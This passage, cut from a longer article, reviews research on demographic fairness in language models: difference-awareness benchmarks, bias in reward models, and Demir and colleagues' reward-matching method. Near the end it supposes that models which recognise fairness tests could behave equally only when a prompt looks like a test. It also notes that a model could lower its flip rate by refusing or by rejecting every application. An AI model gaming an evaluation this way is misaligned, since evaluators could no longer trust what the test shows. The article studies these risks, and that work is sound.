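| Groups overrepresented in occupations | 0.85–0.90 | 0.62–0.87 |
| US discrimination law | 0.75–0.79 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Grounds for asylum | 0.46–0.68 | 0.60–0.74 |
| Which assumption is more harmful | 0.14–0.40 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Which phrase is more harmful | 0.26–0.55 | 0.34–0.58 |
| Affirmative action | 0.70–0.88 | 0.76–0.97 |
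| Cultural appropriation | 0.47–0.61 | 0.68–0.85 |

GPT-5.5 scored at least 0.96 for contextual awareness on harmful assumptions. When it singled out a group, it was nearly always right to do so, but on most of the difference questions it failed to pick the correct group. The layout of the answer options mattered much more for some small models. Gemma 2 9B's score on affirmative action ranged from 0.02 to 0.83, so changing the layout could have led a tester to opposite conclusions about the model.

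Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the normative sets. On affirmative action, it picked the correct group in 76.8% of the difference questions. When they told it to make sure its answer was unbiased and free of stereotypes, the figure fell to 4.8%. (The labels in one table seem to be swapped, but merely repeating the question appears to have left the score at about 63%.)

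The instruction also corrected Luna's tendency to single out a group too readily. Luna's accuracy over both halves of the set fell from 60.4% to 52.4% after the instruction, which implies that the share of equal-treatment questions on which it treated the groups alike rose from 44% to 100%. But Luna almost stopped singling out groups at all, and a flip rate would have recorded this change only as an improvement.

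### Should models treat groups alike?

One good reason to make equal treatment the rule is that models are unreliable at making exceptions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes an earlier audit that asked four commercial models nine questions about race-based medical misconceptions, and every model repeated some debunked claims. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) gives an example in which adding one sentence about diversity, equity and inclusion led a model to bring up demographic groups and switch to a wrong diagnosis. Models also tend to exaggerate real differences between groups, so a model that is allowed to use a difference may use an exaggerated version of it.

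Outsiders can also check whether a model follows a rule of equal treatment. Once a developer allows exceptions, someone has to decide which groups' histories justify one, and the next developer may decide differently. An applicant who loses a job because of a well-meant exception still loses it because of their group. Many people sincerely believe that employers should ignore race, and the affirmative-action set counts their answer as wrong. Wang and colleagues cite research linking this belief with prejudice, but that link doesn't show the belief is mistaken. They do say that people who reject a set's values can leave it out.

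The case against identical treatment is that people start from different positions. A ban on headwear applies to everyone but keeps observant Muslim women out of the job. In Kusner and colleagues' example, a car insurer could charge fair premiums only by using the driver's race. Wang and colleagues argue that ignoring groups makes it easier to blame present gaps on innate differences instead of unfair starting points, and they cite medical research in which algorithms that ignored race were worse at correcting racial disparities. The targeted group can also matter when online moderators decide which posts to escalate first, because an insult that reinforces an existing stereotype may do more harm than the same insult aimed at a dominant group.

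There is little reason to ignore demographic groups when answering questions of fact. If women are overrepresented in an occupation, a model that denies it is wrong, not impartial. Equal treatment is a much better default for decisions about individuals whose files already contain the relevant evidence, and an exception should require a specific reason.

### How reinforcement learning widens differences

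Demir and colleagues adopted a similar default when they tried to train a model to ignore demographic information only where it is irrelevant. They made 2,582 pairs of prompts, which differed either in race (Black or White) or in gender, and sorted them into three classes:

| Class | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant: the advice should be the same | 1,737 | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent: a correct answer needs the attribute | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers |
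| Agnostic: either approach is reasonable | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

The researchers began with a small Qwen model and trained it on 10,000 conversations that didn't mention people. The resulting model treated groups alike but wasn't very helpful. They then applied reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 answers, a reward model scored them, and training made the answers that scored above that prompt's average more likely.

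This made the model more helpful, but it also widened the differences between its answers for different groups. An invented example shows how. Suppose the reward model gives these scores to a warm answer and a direct answer to the same question:

| | Woman's prompt | Man's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Warm answer | 6 | 7 |
| Direct answer | 5 | 8 |

The warm answer scores higher than the direct one for the woman, and the direct answer scores higher for the man. The language model therefore learns to be warm with women and direct with men, even if it started out treating them identically. Both answers score higher for the man than for the woman, but that doesn't affect training, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

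Demir and colleagues found both patterns in a real reward model, Skywork. They had it score the same answers under both versions of each prompt, using only answers without gender words or racial labels. Answers scored higher under the White version in 69.0% of race comparisons and under the male version in 73.8% of gender comparisons. The advantage averaged about 0.24 points in each case and, as in the example, has no effect on training. But answers also scored higher under the version they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. The reward model evidently rewarded subtle tailoring, and training could reinforce that.

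Other reward models have biases too, though not always in a consistent direction. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) reports that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that most of the reward models it tested scored African American English differently from standard American English, but the dialect each of them favoured depended on the topic.

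### Matching expected rewards

One remedy that Demir and colleagues tried is to penalise any gap between the average rewards for the two prompts. If μ is the average for one prompt and μ′ the average for the other, the penalty is

½(μ − μ′)²

In the example, the model that gives the woman a warm answer and the man a direct one has average rewards of 6 and 8, so the penalty is 2. A model that gave both people the direct answer would have average rewards of 5 and 8, so its penalty would be 4.5. The method would penalize identical treatment more than unequal treatment because the reward model scores the two prompts on different scales.

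Their improved version compares both sets of answers under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "she" and "he". Under the woman's prompt, the answer written for her scores 6 and the one written for the man scores 5. Under the man's prompt, the scores are 7 and 8. The gap is 1 under each prompt, so the penalty is ½ × 1² + ½ × 1² = 1. If both people get the same answer, warm or direct, both gaps are zero and so is the penalty.

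Training then adjusts the credit each answer receives. With the setting Demir and colleagues chose, an answer to the woman loses 0.1 points of credit if it scores one point above her other answers only under her own prompt, and gains 0.1 if it does so only under the man's. An answer that scores a point higher under both is unaffected, so the method doesn't achieve equality by discouraging good answers in general. The simpler version does discourage good answers to whichever prompt has the higher average, although the ordinary reward still encourages them.

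### Results for both kinds of pair

In the main experiment, Demir and colleagues trained only on invariant pairs. Three AI judges rated whether answers kept the same substance and tone, assumed the same abilities, and avoided irrelevant comments about the person's group. Ordinary reinforcement learning did worst on all of these, and it also had the largest gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions and the lowest accuracy on questions that required equal treatment. The judges rated the improved matching method highest overall, and it earned about the same reward as the other methods on prompts that mentioned no people.

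One user wanted help finding a health insurance plan for "black grandma". The model with ordinary training recommended "culturally competent" support and a search for a "Black Medicare navigator". The model trained with matching gave mostly practical steps, as it did when the grandmother was White. All of the methods slowed the growth of bias during training, but none stopped it.

A second experiment included dependent pairs and prompts without people, with matching applied only to the invariant pairs. On invariant pairs, the judges again preferred the models trained with a remedy, but the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew as large as it did with ordinary training. On dependent pairs, the judges' ratings fell under ordinary training and held steady with matching. The judges also found that the model trained with matching used demographic information about as well as the one trained ordinarily.

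Ordinary training improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions from Wang and colleagues' sets that required treating groups differently, but the matched model lagged behind. Learning to ignore race and gender on some prompts may have led it to ignore them on others where they mattered. Nearly half of these questions came from the affirmative-action set, though, so people dispute some of the answers it missed.

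On agnostic pairs, matching improved the ratings whether judges applied the standard for invariant answers or the one for dependent answers. All these results come from one small model and one reward model, and the word swap used in training doesn't change names or subtler cues.

### Flip rate as a training target

A developer who trained a model only to lower its flip rate could succeed without making any decision fairer. A model that rejects every loan application never flips, and near-constant answers can still score respectably on fairness measures, as in the triage audit. Refusing to answer whenever a prompt mentions race would also lower the flip rate. Demir and colleagues' starting model shows that a model can treat people equally and still be unhelpful, though their later models were rewarded for helpfulness, which discouraged blank refusals.

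A model can also learn to ignore relevant facts. The best evidence comes from instructions rather than training. When told to be unbiased, GPT-5.6 Luna lost nearly all its correct answers about group differences. Accuracy on equal-treatment questions doesn't reveal this problem, because a model that always answers "no difference" scores 100% on them. In Demir and colleagues' data, at least 379 of the 2,582 pairs (about 15%) need different answers, so a target flip rate of zero would be wrong for those pairs.

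Training can also reduce the differences a test measures while leaving others in place. One of Demir and colleagues' methods penalises the model for assigning different probabilities to the next word under the two prompts. The method did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse in free text, where small differences can accumulate over the course of an answer. When asked about Disneyland rides for a ten-year-old, the model recommended racing and technology for a boy, while its reasons for a girl included "gentle motion" and a safe environment.

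Training can also miss indirect cues. Dialect still affected GPT-3.5's judgements after its extra training, and beliefs about a person's group still influenced Borah and colleagues' retrained classifiers. Recent models often recognise fairness tests, so training on obvious swaps might teach a model to treat people equally mainly when a prompt looks like a test, though this risk is speculative.

### Who decides which pairs should match

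Before a developer can train on only some of the pairs, someone has to label each one as dependent or agnostic. In Demir and colleagues' study, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 wrote the pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labelled them under a policy written with domain experts. Under the policy, a pair is dependent when, for example, one version is factually impossible or the attribute changes a health risk. To label a pair dependent, the model has to cite the specific content that should differ. It labels unclear cases agnostic.

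Demir and colleagues acknowledge that these labels involve value judgements that people could dispute. They label a question about long-term savings as invariant even when it begins "I'm a black person". A user might well mention their race for a reason, such as wanting to hear about Black-owned banks, but another might find that suggestion patronising.

The paper doesn't report how often people agree with the labels, but it does report agreement among the three AI judges that rated the answers. All three gave the same score in 81.0% of ratings on invariant pairs and 72.4% on dependent pairs. Much of this could be chance, because most scores for invariant pairs were near the top of the scale. Three judges who each gave full marks to a random 93% of answers would all agree about 80% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges averaged 0.26 on invariant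 pairs and 0.39 on dependent pairs. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors in the ratings, but not a bias that all three judges share.

Models also differ on which cases call for different treatment. Zhang and colleagues had ten models decide whether each of Wang and colleagues' normative questions called for it before answering the question. The benchmark's answer was "yes" half the time. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6 Luna answered yes in 97% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in 38%. On cultural appropriation, Luna answered yes in 11% and Kimi in almost none. A detailed policy like Demir and colleagues' would probably narrow these differences, but a developer who uses a model to label the pairs may still be training on that model's judgments about fairness.
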